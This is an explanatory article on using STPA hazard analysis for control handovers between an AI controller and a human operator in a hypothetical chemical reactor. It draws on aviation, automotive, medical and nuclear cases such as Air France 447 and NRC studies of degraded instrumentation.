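Humans may trust the automation too much or too little, lack the training to interpret a trigger, or be distracted or unwell. The interface may present a trigger badly, or the display may be obstructed or switched off. Apart from the training data and the radiation, most of this list would also apply to conventional automation in any plant.

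The countermeasures are equally general: structured takeover protocols with backups, better training and decision support, and AI transparent enough for people to trust it the right amount. The authors acknowledge that their analysis depends on current knowledge of AI and does not cover unforeseen behaviour. They tested none of it on a real plant, and they name automated reactor start-up as a logical next case. The paper is best used as a checklist of handover actions to look for, but a plant's own analysts have to supply the contexts.

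### The reactor's handover actions

The table below does this for the running example. A full analysis would also have rows for the operator's and the AI's ordinary adjustments to the flows. The last row contains an action not yet in the design. Suppose the developer has proposed letting the AI take control from an inactive operator, as in Mascherona and colleagues' list, and the analyst has added an arrow for it.

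| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI requests takeover | **UCA-1:** AI does not request takeover when the water valve is almost fully open and catalyst is reacting [H-2.1] | **UCA-2:** AI requests takeover while it can still control the reactor and the operator is handling an upset on another unit [H-2.3] | **UCA-3:** AI requests takeover less than X seconds before the water valve is fully open, while catalyst is reacting [H-2.1] | **UCA-4:** AI clears the request from the screen before the operator has taken control, while the fault remains and catalyst is reacting [H-2.3] |
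| Operator takes control | **UCA-5:** Operator does not take control when a fault has stopped the AI from adjusting the flows and catalyst is reacting [H-2.3] | **UCA-6:** Operator takes control when the flows must change faster than a person can adjust them [H-2.1, H-2.2] | **UCA-7:** Operator takes control more than Y seconds after the request, while spare cooling is running out [H-2.1] | N/A |
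| AI releases control | **UCA-8:** AI does not release control when the operator has taken it to shut off the catalyst [H-2.2] | **UCA-9:** AI releases control when the manual flow controls are out of service and catalyst is reacting [H-2.3] | **UCA-10:** AI releases control before the operator has taken it, while catalyst is reacting [H-2.3] | N/A |
| Operator returns control | **UCA-11:** Operator does not return control when the flows must change faster than a person can adjust them [H-2.1, H-2.2] | **UCA-12:** Operator returns control while the fault behind the request is still present and catalyst is reacting [H-2.1, H-2.2] | **UCA-13:** Operator returns control before the AI has received the current valve positions, while catalyst is reacting [H-2.1, H-2.2] | N/A |
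| AI takes control from an inactive operator | **UCA-14:** AI does not take control when the operator has collapsed and catalyst is reacting [H-2.3] | **UCA-15:** AI takes control while the operator is deliberately keeping the catalyst valve shut [H-2.2] | **UCA-16:** AI takes control after the remaining cooling has become too small to bring the temperature down [H-2.1] | N/A |

Some of the most useful findings come from comparing entries. Under UCA-5, the operator must take over when the AI has stopped adjusting the flows, but under UCA-6, the operator must not take over when the flows need to change faster than a person can manage. If the AI fails during a fast phase of the batch, both contexts apply and the operator has no safe choice. No procedure or training can fix this, so the plant needs an automatic response for that phase, as Bainbridge recommended for failures that develop fully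 within seconds.

UCA-14 and UCA-15 conflict in a different way. An operator who has collapsed and an operator who is deliberately leaving the catalyst shut both send no commands, and the AI receives little else from the desk. If the software has only the feedback shown on the diagram, avoiding one of these UCAs will sometimes mean committing the other. The developer has to find a way to tell the two operators apart or drop the proposal. The proposal also conflicts with the rule that the operator has final authority.

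Leveson and Thomas advise rechecking every "N/A". "Operator takes control" has one because it takes only a single button press. If the design instead required the operator to select manual mode and then confirm it for each valve, the operator could stop halfway, causing the kind of incomplete transfer that occurred at Arkansas Nuclear One.

X and Y still need values, and both have to allow for the slower controller. The AI might recalculate the flows every second, while the operator needs half a minute to read the screens.

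### Actions that are unsafe only in combination

Each entry in the table describes something one controller does or fails to do. None of the four columns prompts the analyst to look for joint failures. An analyst who thinks of one can still describe it in this format, whatever it is, because the context can mention the other controller, as in UCA-10.

In the revised design, where the controllers share authority over the water, both might respond to a rise in temperature by adding more of it. Either increase would be right on its own, but together they chill the reactor until the reaction stops, which is hazard H-3.

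The AI and the operator may also both fail to act. For example, a sensor fault stops the AI from adjusting anything, but the operator sees that the AI is switched on and leaves the reactor alone. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers working in parallel can suffer from diffusion of responsibility and make assumptions about what the other is doing.

The operator and the AI may also each wait for the other to act. After a repair, the operator presses "give control" and waits for the AI to confirm. The AI is programmed to confirm only once the flows are steady, but they won't become steady until somebody adjusts them.

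Kopeikin's STPA-Teaming, the extension built around the nine interactions, gives analysts a systematic way to search for such cases, each of which Kopeikin and colleagues call an "unsafe combination of control actions". The analyst first lists every combination of controllers giving and not giving each action. If two controllers can each give the same two actions, there are four yes-or-no choices and so 16 combinations, from "neither controller gives either action" to "both give both". The analyst then asks in what context, if any, each combination would lead to a hazard.

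A separate list for timing pairs the start or end of one controller's action with the start or end of the other's. For example, the first controller may start or end its action before the second controller starts its own. Kopeikin and colleagues list eight such orderings for the same two controllers and two actions.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly. Three controllers that can each give or not give the same three actions already have 512 combinations. Kopeikin keeps the list manageable with an abstraction-based algorithm that also automates part of the work.

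The reactor is simpler, because the AI can set the flows only in AI mode and the operator only in manual mode. That leaves four combinations:

| AI sets flows | Operator sets flows | A context in which this leads to a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Catalyst is reacting [H-2.3] |
| Yes | No | The water valve is fully open, and the AI's rules forbid it to reduce the catalyst [H-2.1] |
| No | Yes | The flows must change faster than a person can adjust them [H-2.1, H-2.2] |
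| Yes | Yes | The AI and the operator are aiming for different temperatures [H-2.1] |

In normal operation, the conventional controller should follow only one source of settings, so the situation in the last row should never occur. The table includes it because STPA assumes that such a safeguard might fail.

The orderings include a less obvious case, in which *the AI stops setting the flows before the operator starts setting them, while catalyst is reacting [H-2.3].* Suppose the AI sends a takeover request in good time. Twenty seconds later the operator presses "take control", and the AI releases control at once, as designed. The operator then reads the temperature, pressure and valve positions, decides what to do, and enters a new water flow 45 seconds after pressing the button. For those 45 seconds the conventional controller holds the last settings, and neither the AI nor the operator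 adjusts them.

None of the 16 UCAs in the earlier table describes this, because the request was early enough, the operator accepted within the limit, and the AI kept control until the operator took it. A row for the operator's flow settings might have included it as "operator sets the water flow too late after taking control". That would be accurate, but it would make the operator look slow, and the likely remedy would be more training. The combination also includes the AI, which may have been able to keep adjusting the water for another 45 seconds. It stopped because the design rule is to keep adjusting "until the operator takes control", and whoever wrote the rule assumed that taking control and starting to use it were the same event.

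A timing diagram can make such gaps easier to find. Wijayratne (2024), in *Unsafe Control Actions in the Time Domain*, reports that a Boeing flight-test team had little trouble with losses, hazards and control structures but found developing the UCAs "grueling" and turned to timing diagrams. For the reactor, the analyst could draw one bar for the time the AI is setting the flows and another for the time the operator is. The 45 seconds would then appear as a space between the bars.

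To correct this, the analyst can add a constraint that the AI must keep setting the flows until the operator starts to set them. The constraint should apply only when the AI itself asked for the takeover and the fault behind the request has left it able to control the flows. An operator who takes control because the AI is overheating the reactor needs the AI to stop immediately, not after the first manual setting. Because the constraint creates an overlap in authority, the analyst has to check it against the other orderings before adopting it.

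## Tracing late, missing and misleading feedback

In step 4, analysts work out the loss scenarios behind each UCA. In the reactor's table, UCA-5 covered any fault that stops the AI from adjusting the flows. A version limited to one fault makes a better starting point:

**UCA-5a:** Operator does not take control when the AI has lost valid cooling data and catalyst is reacting [H-2.1, H-2.3].

"Cooling data" here means the water-flow reading, which the AI uses to work out how much heat the cooling removes. If the reading stops or becomes inaccurate, the AI may set the wrong flow (H-2.1) or stop adjusting the flows (H-2.3).

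### Four classes of scenario

Analysts used to build scenarios from a diagram of a control loop with possible flaws written around it. Some complained that this felt improvised next to the strict format for UCAs. Thomas responded with a more formal procedure, set out in two sets of teaching slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024) and the fuller *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2024). The procedure sorts scenarios into four classes, according to where in the loop the trouble starts. The classes were already in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. The new part is a fixed wording for each class, which lets an analyst derive all four directly from a UCA:

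| Class | Where the trouble starts | Scenario for UCA-5a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller | The displays correctly show that the AI has lost valid cooling data, but the operator does not take control |
| 2 | Feedback | The AI has lost valid cooling data, but the displays do not adequately show it |
| 3 | Control path | The operator gives the "take control" command, but the AI does not receive it |
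| 4 | Controlled process | The AI receives the command but does not release control |

The AI counts as the controlled process here because "take control" runs from the operator to the AI on the control structure.

For the last two rows, the analyst reverses the UCA by assuming the operator does the right thing, then asks how the reactor could still end up as if the operator had done nothing. The wording changes with the type of UCA. In UCA-12, the operator returns control while the fault is still present. Its control-path scenario is that the operator does not return control but the AI receives the command anyway, perhaps because an old command was stuck in a buffer. For a timing problem such as UCA-7, where the operator takes control too late, the feedback scenario is that the right information arrives late.

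Thomas has analysts look for solutions as soon as they have these broad scenarios, before they work out detailed causes. This can save a lot of work. For example, a hard-wired switch that disconnects the AI from the conventional controller would deal with a lost "take control" message whatever caused the loss. If the analysts find no broad solution, they refine the scenario into specific causes and look again.

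The simplest way to refine a scenario is to ask people who know the plant. In one real project this took under 15 minutes. For more rigour, the analyst can go through a general model of a controller: its responsibilities, its decision rules, its process model, how it interprets inputs, what mode it is in, and what other inputs it receives. An operator might see the warning about cooling data and still leave the AI in control because shift management has said to keep it running, because another reading looks reassuring, or because their mental model is wrong. The analysis of the operator goes back only as far as the information the operator received, so if the reassuring reading was false, the cause belongs with the feedback scenarios.

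Experts readily list broken sensors and cut cables, so Thomas also requires them to list causes in which nothing has failed. The example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which shut off its engines during descent and hit the surface at about 50 miles per hour. The experts assume that its touchdown sensor worked as specified but indicated a landing while the craft was still in the air. The sensor responded to vibration, so the vibration must have passed its threshold. The experts then ask what could shake the footpads before landing. One answer is the unfolding of the lander's legs, which is what happened.

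The same reasoning works for the reactor. Suppose the flow meter works correctly and shows a normal flow, but the condenser is getting too little water. A normal amount of water must be passing the meter, so the experts should look for places where it could escape between the meter and the condenser, such as an open bypass line.

Thomas lists 14 applications over eight years, among them spacecraft, aircraft, cars, nuclear systems and software at Google and Qualcomm, and reports that all of them found scenarios people had overlooked. Industry trials also found catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems after certification but before operation, and deficiencies in nuclear control systems that had been missed during licensing. This impressive record comes from the method's developer, and the slides don't include how many scenarios each project found or missed. They also don't describe a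 trial in which a second team re-examined the same system using the older procedure, and a fresh look by any method might have found something new. Thomas acknowledges that the extra rules take longer to teach and that it is unclear whether the analysis also takes longer.

### Five kinds of feedback flaw

"The displays do not adequately show it" is still too broad to act on. For a takeover, it helps to distinguish feedback that is absent, delayed, wrong, displayed but unnoticed, or correct about the plant but uninformative about the AI, because fixing one problem may not fix another.

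Much of the evidence on how such flaws affect operators comes from nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collected it in *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), which draws on experiments, plant events and an analysis of one control system. The report updates a 2010 draft and covers conventional digital automation, not AI. Many of the experiments tested students on simple simulated processes, so they are weak evidence of how trained operators behave.

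Feedback can be missing because nobody designed it, or because it exists but does not arrive. A failed alarm is easy to miss because it looks the same as a working alarm that has not been triggered. At one nuclear plant, the overhead alarm panel locked up and the crew worked without it for more than an hour. An operator noticed only when an alarm came through on an auxiliary printer and the matching window on the panel stayed dark. Similarly, an AI sends no takeover request whether it is healthy or its fault detection has crashed, so the operator needs a continuing sign that the detection is running. For displays, the NRC guidance suggests a simple sign such as a clock, which stops if the screen freezes.

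Delayed feedback slows operators down and can also lead them to take the wrong control actions. An operator who raises a pump's speed and sees no change may raise it again, overshoot, and then overcorrect the other way. The NRC retells a case from a chemical plant where a process upset overloaded the control computer, which stopped updating the screens. The operators didn't know this and moved valves fully open or fully closed while they waited for the display to respond, which made the upset worse until relief valves lifted and the unit went into emergency shutdown. Someone who has just taken over the reactor could easily do the same with the water valve.

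Wrong readings are hardest to catch when they agree with one another. For example, a tank might have sensors for its level and outflow, and a display that calculates the inflow from those two. If the level sensor drifts upward, the display shows a rising level and a larger inflow, which are consistent but wrong. A third sensor that measured the inflow directly would contradict the calculated value. Reising and Sanderson tested the effect of having more sensors with 44 students and a simulated pasteurising plant. Only the group that had both a graphical display and the full set of sensors diagnosed more than half of the faults correctly. The group that had the same display but fewer sensors did worst.

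The reactor's display of spare cooling capacity has this weakness because it is also a calculated value. If the display and the AI both rely on the same faulty flow meter, they will agree, and checking one against the other will falsely reassure the operator.

Professional crews do better than students. The Halden Reactor Project in Norway put two nuclear crews through five simulated accidents, four of them with missing or incorrect readings. The crews noticed most of the bad readings. Usually someone pointed out a suspicious value to the whole crew, who then compared it with other instruments. Sometimes they opened a valve and saw that a reading didn't change as it should. They still lost time and used some incorrect procedures because of the instrument failures. Two crews are too few for statistics, but the reactor's single operator may find such errors harder to catch, with no crew to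 consult and, while the AI is in control, no valves to test.

Operators can also miss information that is on a screen. The NRC study examined 22 possible failures of one valve controller in a working plant's feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators. It worked out on paper what each failure would do and what the operators would see. Five failures ended automatic control, so operators had to take over by hand. In all five, some display showed information about the problem, but no alarm sounded. In three, a backup controller switched itself to manual mode, leaving operators in control of the valve, possibly without knowing it. Of the other 17 failures, which left automatic control working, 8 gave the operators no indication at all.

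Thomas's classes overlap slightly here. A message on a page nobody has open is a feedback problem, since the operator can't use it. If the operator read the message and carried on, the problem is in the controller class. Either label is fine if the scenario is specific enough for a designer to act on.

The remaining flaw arises because the operator is supervising another controller. Suppose the operator's screen correctly shows the reactor at 80 degrees, normal pressure and the water valve two-thirds open, but doesn't show that the AI has been using the same stored flow reading for the past three minutes. The plant looks normal because conditions haven't changed yet, and when they do, the AI will respond to the old reading. Checking the sensors more carefully won't reveal everything about the AI's state either, since valid sensor data can still lie outside the range of the AI's training data.

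One of the feedwater failures comes close to this. The main computer received a false signal that the valve controller was in manual mode, so it stopped calculating and began copying the controller's output. But the controller was still in automatic mode, following the computer's instructions. With each following the other, neither was regulating the water level. The computer's screen showed a warning, again without an audible alarm, and the level reading could have looked normal for some time.

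The NRC guidance recommends that displays mark data as valid, invalid or unvalidated, and distinguish direct measurements from calculated values. It also calls for an alarm when a control system can no longer do its job. At the reactor, "cooling data invalid for 40 seconds" could appear next to the line that shows who is in control. However, Thomas lists too much information among the common causes of inadequate feedback, and a failing sensor may set off a dozen other alarms just as the AI requests help.

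### Is there enough time to take over?

A delay of 30 seconds may be harmless in one phase of a batch and disastrous in another. STPA identifies late requests and late responses as unsafe, but it does not give values for X and Y in UCA-3 and UCA-7. The analyst needs to supplement STPA with a separate calculation to find them.

The figures below are invented. Suppose the pressure will exceed its design limit 240 seconds after the AI loses valid cooling data, unless someone restores the cooling in time.

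| Stage | Time needed | Total so far | Total if the request comes 30 s earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI detects that the data are invalid | 60 s | 60 s | 30 s |
| Takeover request reaches the operator | 10 s | 70 s | 40 s |
| Operator understands the situation | 90 s | 160 s | 130 s |
| Operator acts | 30 s | 190 s | 160 s |
| Plant responds | 60 s | 250 s | 220 s |

The takeover takes 250 seconds, but only 240 are available, so it fails by 10 seconds. Each stage looks reasonable by itself. The event log would show that the operator finished acting 50 seconds before the pressure passed its limit, which might lead an investigator to look for the cause elsewhere. If the AI detected the bad data in 30 seconds instead of 60, the request would come 30 seconds earlier, leaving a margin of 20 seconds.

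The designer can find the deadline for the request by working backwards. The plant needs the last 60 seconds and the operator needs the 120 before that, so the request has to reach the operator within 60 seconds of the data going bad. "Operator acts" has to include entering a new water flow, because stopping the clock when the operator presses "take control" would leave out the kind of gap shown in the earlier timing diagram.

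The 90 seconds for understanding is the least certain figure, because each of the five feedback flaws can lengthen it. It also depends on how long operators have worked with the AI. The NRC describes simulator sessions in which nuclear crews lost a computerised procedure system that had let one or two people do work that used to take three. The crews went back to paper procedures and coped well. But the failure came early in the exercise, and the crews were new to the computerised system, so they still knew paper best. A time measured soon after an AI is installed could therefore be too short for operators who have relied on it for years.

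A single number per stage also hides how much people and situations vary. In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Lance Sherry and Jomana Bashatah, systems engineers at George Mason University, compare the time available before the hazard with the time needed to recognise the problem, react and get a response from the machine, treating both as ranges. An operator at the reactor who needed 115 seconds to understand the situation, instead of 90, would use up the 20-second margin and finish 5 seconds late.

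Sherry and Bashatah propose that regulators require a test based on these ranges. For each hazard, the manufacturer would establish the shortest, most likely and longest time available, then show how often operators fail to finish in time. This requires many repetitions, which can be simulated. The time for each step depends on how often operators perform it and on the cue for it. The cue may be clearly labelled and in view, lost in clutter, out of sight, or missing, in which case the operator has to remember the step. The system would pass if fewer than 0.1 per cent of attempts were late, which is fewer than 10 in 10,000 simulated takeovers.

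Sherry and Bashatah argue for a new standard partly because the current one is old. US guidance for testing airliners assumes a pilot takes one second to detect a malfunction of the flight controls or autopilot and three seconds to react. They trace the three seconds to a document from July 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which malfunction is coming, while a pilot on a routine flight expects none.

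Of 48 car crashes studied, 35 had usable data, including ten rear-end crashes. The driver could not have prevented seven of those ten, because stopping in time would have required braking harder than 0.7 g. In the other three, harder braking could have prevented the collision. The seven crashes support the argument that designers should check whether intervention is possible before they rely on it. But crash data can't show how often intervention fails, because they exclude drivers who avoided a crash by intervening.

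The approach carries over to control rooms better than the numbers do. A driver has seconds and is already at the wheel, whereas a control-room operator may have minutes but be busy with another unit. Sherry and Bashatah do not explain why 0.1 per cent is acceptable, and a plant that could release toxic gas over a town may need a stricter limit. Their measure also counts only late responses, so it would not count the error of an operator who trusts a false flow reading and promptly cuts the cooling water.

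## Tracing errors in the operator's mental model

An operator can fail to take over safely even with accurate displays and plenty of time. In the first of Thomas's four classes, the screens correctly show that the AI has lost valid cooling data, but the operator still leaves the AI in control. An analyst who finds this scenario may want to record it as "operator error" and move on to the next one.

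### What "operator error" leaves out

UCA-5a already records that the operator does not take control. Calling this an error only confirms that it was wrong, and it leads to weak remedies, such as reminding the operator to pay attention.

When older hazard analysis methods cover the operator at all, they mostly estimate the probability that the operator will fail. Thornberry's 2014 MIT thesis, *Extending the Human Controller Methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, argues that calling poor performance "human error" explains little about accidents and does not make human control safer. If an analyst estimates that operators miss one takeover request in 200, a manager can compare that risk with others, but a designer still doesn't know what to change.

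An analyst using STPA assumes that the operator was trying to run the plant properly and looks for why the action seemed right at the time. Harrington (2025) gives a hospital example in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*. In 2017 a nurse in Tennessee gave a patient the wrong drug, and the patient died. The unit was badly short of staff. The nurse moved between departments and had less experience in this one than a specialist would. The drug cabinet had been through a hazard analysis and the nurse had years of training, but nobody had looked as closely at the conditions in which the nurse used the cabinet. Prosecutors charged the nurse, while the managers faced less scrutiny, although another nurse could have made the same mistake in the same conditions.

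An analysis done during design has no accident to explain and nobody to blame, so a story about why an action seemed reasonable to the operator only has to be plausible enough to be worth checking. This answers the objection that a good enough story can make almost any action look reasonable, and that some operators really are careless. The greater risk is that analysts never check their stories with anyone who does the job.

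### From Thornberry's categories to France's three questions

Thornberry added two categories of cause to STPA's analysis of human controllers, making five. One is flawed detection and interpretation of feedback, when a person misses a signal or mistakes it for something else. The other is inappropriate affordance of action, when a person's surroundings allow or encourage an action they shouldn't take. At the reactor, a "give control" button that stays lit while the AI is still faulty encourages the operator to press it.

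Thornberry also redefined three of the five categories in terms of process states, the conditions in the system and its surroundings that make an action safe or unsafe. The test case was the In-Trail Procedure, which lets an aircraft over the ocean climb or descend past another with less spacing than usual. Thornberry extended an existing STPA of the procedure and found further causes and some new unsafe control actions.

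Three years later, another MIT student, Megan France, judged that no widely accepted, easy-to-use method for examining human behaviour with STPA had yet emerged. France's 2017 thesis, *Engineering for Humans*, offers one, based on three questions:

1. How did the operator choose which action to perform?
2. What did the operator know or believe about the system?
3. How did the operator come to have that knowledge or those beliefs?

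*Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations* (Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten, 2021) lists prompts for each question. For the choice of action, the analyst considers the operator's goals, whether those goals conflict with each other or with what the designer assumed, and what other actions were available. The analyst also considers whether the operator acted from habit, followed a rule or reasoned the problem through, and whether they were tired or short of time.

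The second question covers three kinds of belief. Beliefs about **process state** concern what the system is doing now, including its mode. Beliefs about **process behaviour** concern what it will do next and how it will respond to a command. Beliefs about the **environment** concern things such as the weather, how familiar the situation is, and what other controllers are doing. For the third question, the analyst asks which signals stand out, which ones the operator monitors because they expect them to matter, and how much effort it takes to find the others.

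The analyst works backwards from an unsafe control action. In *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, a joint project of General Motors and MIT, Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016) start with a driver who does not brake when the automated parking computer fails to react to an obstacle. They list what the driver needs to get right: whether the parking system is on, whether it is reacting properly, and whether an obstacle is in the car's path. Then they ask how each belief could be wrong. For instance, the driver may think the system is on when it has switched itself off, having either missed the change or noticed it without understanding it. A louder chime might help a driver who missed the change but would do little for one who did not understand it.

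Next, they assume that all the driver's beliefs are correct and look for other reasons the driver might not brake. The driver may not know that the brake pedal works during automated parking, may be trying to switch the system off instead, or may still be waiting for the car to react. An accurate mental model therefore does not guarantee a safe action.

The procedure also accounts for drivers who know they are missing information. A driver who is unsure whether a pedestrian is in the way may stop and check, but one who wrongly believes the way is clear has no reason to.

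Green and colleagues compared four designs with increasing automation. When the system only steered, they found 42 unsafe control actions for the driver and 5 for the computer. When it also braked, changed gear, accelerated and watched for obstacles, they found 44 for the driver and 28 for the computer. Automating these extra tasks did not reduce the driver's count, presumably because drivers can also make mistakes when supervising the system and stepping in. The counts do not measure how often any of these mistakes would happen or how serious they would be.

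Phillips and colleagues point out that answering one of France's questions also helps to answer the others, since beliefs influence choices. They also note that people sometimes act to find something out, a motive an analyst might miss. They studied a Dutch port where truck drivers ignored signs diverting them from closed terminals, and suggest that some may drive to the gate to see for themselves. An operator at the reactor might likewise leave the AI in control for another minute to see whether it moves the valve.

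### Mode confusion

Mode confusion is a wrong belief about which mode the automation is in. In France's scheme, it is an error about process state. It often leads to an error about process behaviour, because the operator expects the automation to act as it would in the mode they believe it is in. An operator who knows the correct mode can also misunderstand what the automation does in it. This is only an error about process behaviour, and a clearer mode indicator won't correct it.

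People can also change a mode without realising it. *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions* (Thomas, 2018) describes a driver who briefly grabs the steering wheel during automated parking. This switches the system off, but the driver thinks it is still on and does not steer.

Thomas also analyses the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck a sea wall while landing at San Francisco. The pilot flying had disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, then switched itself to a mode called HOLD, in which it would not add power if the aircraft became too slow. With the autopilot off, the pilots could end HOLD by turning off both of their flight directors, which display steering guidance. Thomas's *STPA intro* (2020) recounts that the pilot flying called for the flight directors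 to go off and the other pilot replied "okay".

The pilot flying assumed that both were now off and that the autothrottle was therefore out of HOLD and would add power when needed. It was still in HOLD, so the engines stayed at idle as the aircraft sank below its proper path. The autothrottle would "wake up" in other modes, as the pilot expected, but the pilot was mistaken about the current mode because of a one-word reply.

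### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 shows what can happen when automation suddenly returns control to people. On the night of 31 May 2009, ice clogged the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The airspeed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also changed from "normal law", in which the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. The pilot flying raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died.

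France and Thomas (2017), in a conference paper also called *Engineering for Humans*, use the accident to demonstrate the method. They take "aircraft collides with terrain" as the loss and "loss of lift during flight" as the hazard, and examine the control action "increase pitch", which means raising the nose. A pilot may need to do this to avoid the ground, but in a stall it makes the stall worse. They therefore trace the unsafe control action *the pilot flying increases pitch while the aircraft is in a stall or approaching one*.

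They then look for reasons why a trained pilot would do this:

- **Choice of action:** The pilot may have expected manual control to be easier at a higher altitude, where the skies were clearer.
- **Beliefs:** The pilot may have thought that the aircraft was not stalling, that it was still in normal law, and that the computers would prevent a stall.
- **How the beliefs arose:** The pilot had too little training in high-altitude stalls to expect one, and so did not recognise the shaking of the aircraft as part of a stall.

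The second belief is mode confusion, and the third follows from it. In normal law, pulling back on the stick would have been much less dangerous. France and Thomas suggest making the change to alternate law more conspicuous and improving training in high-altitude stalls.

The accident investigation complicates the first suggestion. According to FlightGlobal, a cockpit screen displayed "ALTN LAW (PROT LOST)" and the other pilot read it aloud, but it is not certain that either pilot understood it. If they noticed the change without understanding it, a more conspicuous message might not have helped. *Taking a Closer Look at Flight Crew Handling of Complex Failures* (Reitsma, Fucke and colleagues, 2017) examined ten other incidents and found a similar weakness. It uses almost the same message as an example of how crews are left to remember which functions a mode still supports. A message such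 as "the aircraft can now stall" would at least state the consequence.

The investigators also found a reason for the nose-up inputs that is not in France and Thomas's scenario. The flight director's guidance bars disappeared when the autopilot disconnected, then returned several times. Each time they returned, they directed the pilot to raise the nose (AIN, *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands*, 2012). The pilot may have been following them. A stall warning also sounded continuously for 54 seconds (AVweb, *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*), so the crew had conflicting cues. The chief investigator said the two co-pilots never understood that they were in a stall (DW, *Pilot error, sensors blamed*, 2012).

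France and Thomas present their scenario as one of many possible ones, so its omission of the flight director does not refute it. The omission does show how easily analysts can stop at the first convincing story. France and Thomas also wrote five years after the final report, when the main causes were public. Their demonstration therefore shows that the three questions can organise the known causes of an accident, but not that analysts would have found those causes before it happened.

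Their model also covers only one person at a time, but in this accident one pilot read out the message while the other was flying. *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure* (Salmon, Walker and Stanton, 2016) analyses the same accident using distributed situation awareness, which treats awareness as spread across people and equipment. An STPA analyst can cover some of this by drawing each pilot as a separate controller and tracing what passes between them.

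This case matters for handovers because so much changed at once. The autopilot disconnected because the airspeed data were bad, so the pilots took over with the same bad data. The aircraft would also now respond differently to the stick. Something similar could happen with the reactor's AI. If the AI normally adds catalyst no faster than the cooling can handle, that limit may disappear when the operator takes control. The operator could know who is in control and still be wrong about what the plant will now allow.

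### The operator who thinks the AI is controlling the water

Suppose the reactor's AI has lost its water-flow reading and stopped adjusting the cooling water, leaving the valve where it was. The operator's screen shows "flow data invalid", but no takeover request has arrived. The screen also displays "AI in control" because the AI has not released control. The label correctly shows who has authority, but the operator takes it to mean that the AI is still adjusting the water.

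France's questions suggest several reasons why leaving the AI in control might look right:

| What the analyst asks about | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Choice of action | Shift management reviews every takeover, so the operator waits for clearer evidence |
| Belief about process state | The AI is still adjusting the water |
| Belief about process behaviour | The AI always requests a takeover when it cannot cope |
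| Belief about the environment | The cooling water is as cold as it was this morning |
| How the beliefs arose | The screen says "AI in control", and every earlier handover began with a request |

Together, these make a loss scenario. The operator reads "flow data invalid", treats it as a job for the instrument workshop, and phones a technician. The valve isn't moving, but it rarely moves during steady running. For two years the AI has sent a request whenever it needed help, so the operator assumes that nothing is wrong when no request arrives. Meanwhile, as the afternoon gets hotter, the cooling water warms up and the reactor's temperature begins to rise.

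The best remedy depends on which answer is true. If the operator thinks the AI is still adjusting the water, the screen could show "AI in control" and "water flow: not being adjusted" as separate items. If the operator knows the AI has stopped but expects it to switch to a backup meter, the designers could add that function or make clear that it doesn't exist. If the operator understands the situation but is worried about the takeover review, a better screen won't help, and shift management has to change how it treats takeovers that turn out to be unnecessary.

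The analyst should also repeat the exercise assuming all the operator's beliefs are correct, as Green and colleagues did. The operator may know that nobody is adjusting the water but decide to get the meter repaired first, expecting the technician to take two minutes. That could be sensible in a cold reactor, but in the earlier timing example a two-minute repair would use up half of the 240 seconds available.

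### Asking the people who do the job

The answers in the table are guesses. Phillips and colleagues had a similar limitation in their port analysis, which produced more than 400 scenarios. They had not yet interviewed the truck drivers, and worked from documents, interviews with two port managers and their own understanding of the drivers' situation.

*Applying H-STPA on a nuclear I&C system* (2026) uses H-STPA, France's extension, to examine the feedwater control system of a Finnish nuclear plant ("I&C" stands for instrumentation and control). Researchers at VTT based interviews with experienced operators on France's method, to find out why someone might act unsafely. They focused on two manual control actions and the related unsafe control actions, and identified 15 additional, detailed loss scenarios.

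The result suggests that operators can supply reasons that engineers working from diagrams do not think of. It also comes from outside MIT, where Leveson supervised both Thornberry's and France's theses. An earlier analysis at VTT, *Applying priority informed STPA to a nuclear I&C system*, found about 400 loss scenarios for 18 control actions in a digital feedwater system, or about 22 per action. At that rate, two actions would have about 44 scenarios, and fifteen more would be an increase of about a third, though manual actions may well not be typical.

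The count doesn't show whether the improvement came from France's questions or simply from talking to operators. Finding out would require comparing these interviews with ones that used ordinary STPA questions. The count also doesn't show how many of the 15 scenarios could lead to serious harm, how many of them the plant already guards against, or how many other scenarios the interviews missed. Severity and existing safeguards matter because finding one unguarded path to a loss is more useful than finding 15 variations on a known one.

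The study is also only indirect evidence about AI handovers, because it concerns manual actions in a conventional control system. Experienced operators can explain why they might distrust a particular gauge, but they can't draw on experience of an AI that the plant hasn't installed yet. For a new system, analysts would probably have to walk operators through a simulated takeover before asking France's questions about what they did.

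### Templates for analysts without human-factors training

Analysts need to know what to ask, whether they are interviewing people or guessing, but many engineers have little training in human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits affect their work. Harrington's thesis, which builds on France's, is meant for these engineers. It concentrates on people above the operator, such as managers and regulators, but much of it also applies to operators.

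Harrington adapts Thomas's general model of a controller to people. Unlike a computer, which can process every input it receives, a person has to choose what to attend to. Harrington also replaces the computer's mode with the person's current goal, because two people given the same information may act differently if their goals differ. Harrington then uses this model and human-factors research to derive 113 templates for loss scenarios, with blanks for the controller, the action and the context.

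One template describes a controller who knows that an action is necessary but wrongly believes that another controller has already taken it. For the reactor, this becomes "The operator knows that the water flow must increase but believes that the AI has already increased it, and the AI has not." An analyst could find the running example's central error this way without knowing the term "mode confusion". Another template covers several readings that seem independent but share a source, which is the weakness of the reactor's spare-capacity display.

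An earlier study of home medical tests found six scenarios for an unsafe control action in which the US Food and Drug Administration acts too late against the maker of a faulty test. Harrington tried the templates on the same action and found 11 more. Harrington says this was not a rigorous validation and proposes having two similar groups analyze the same system, with only one using the templates.

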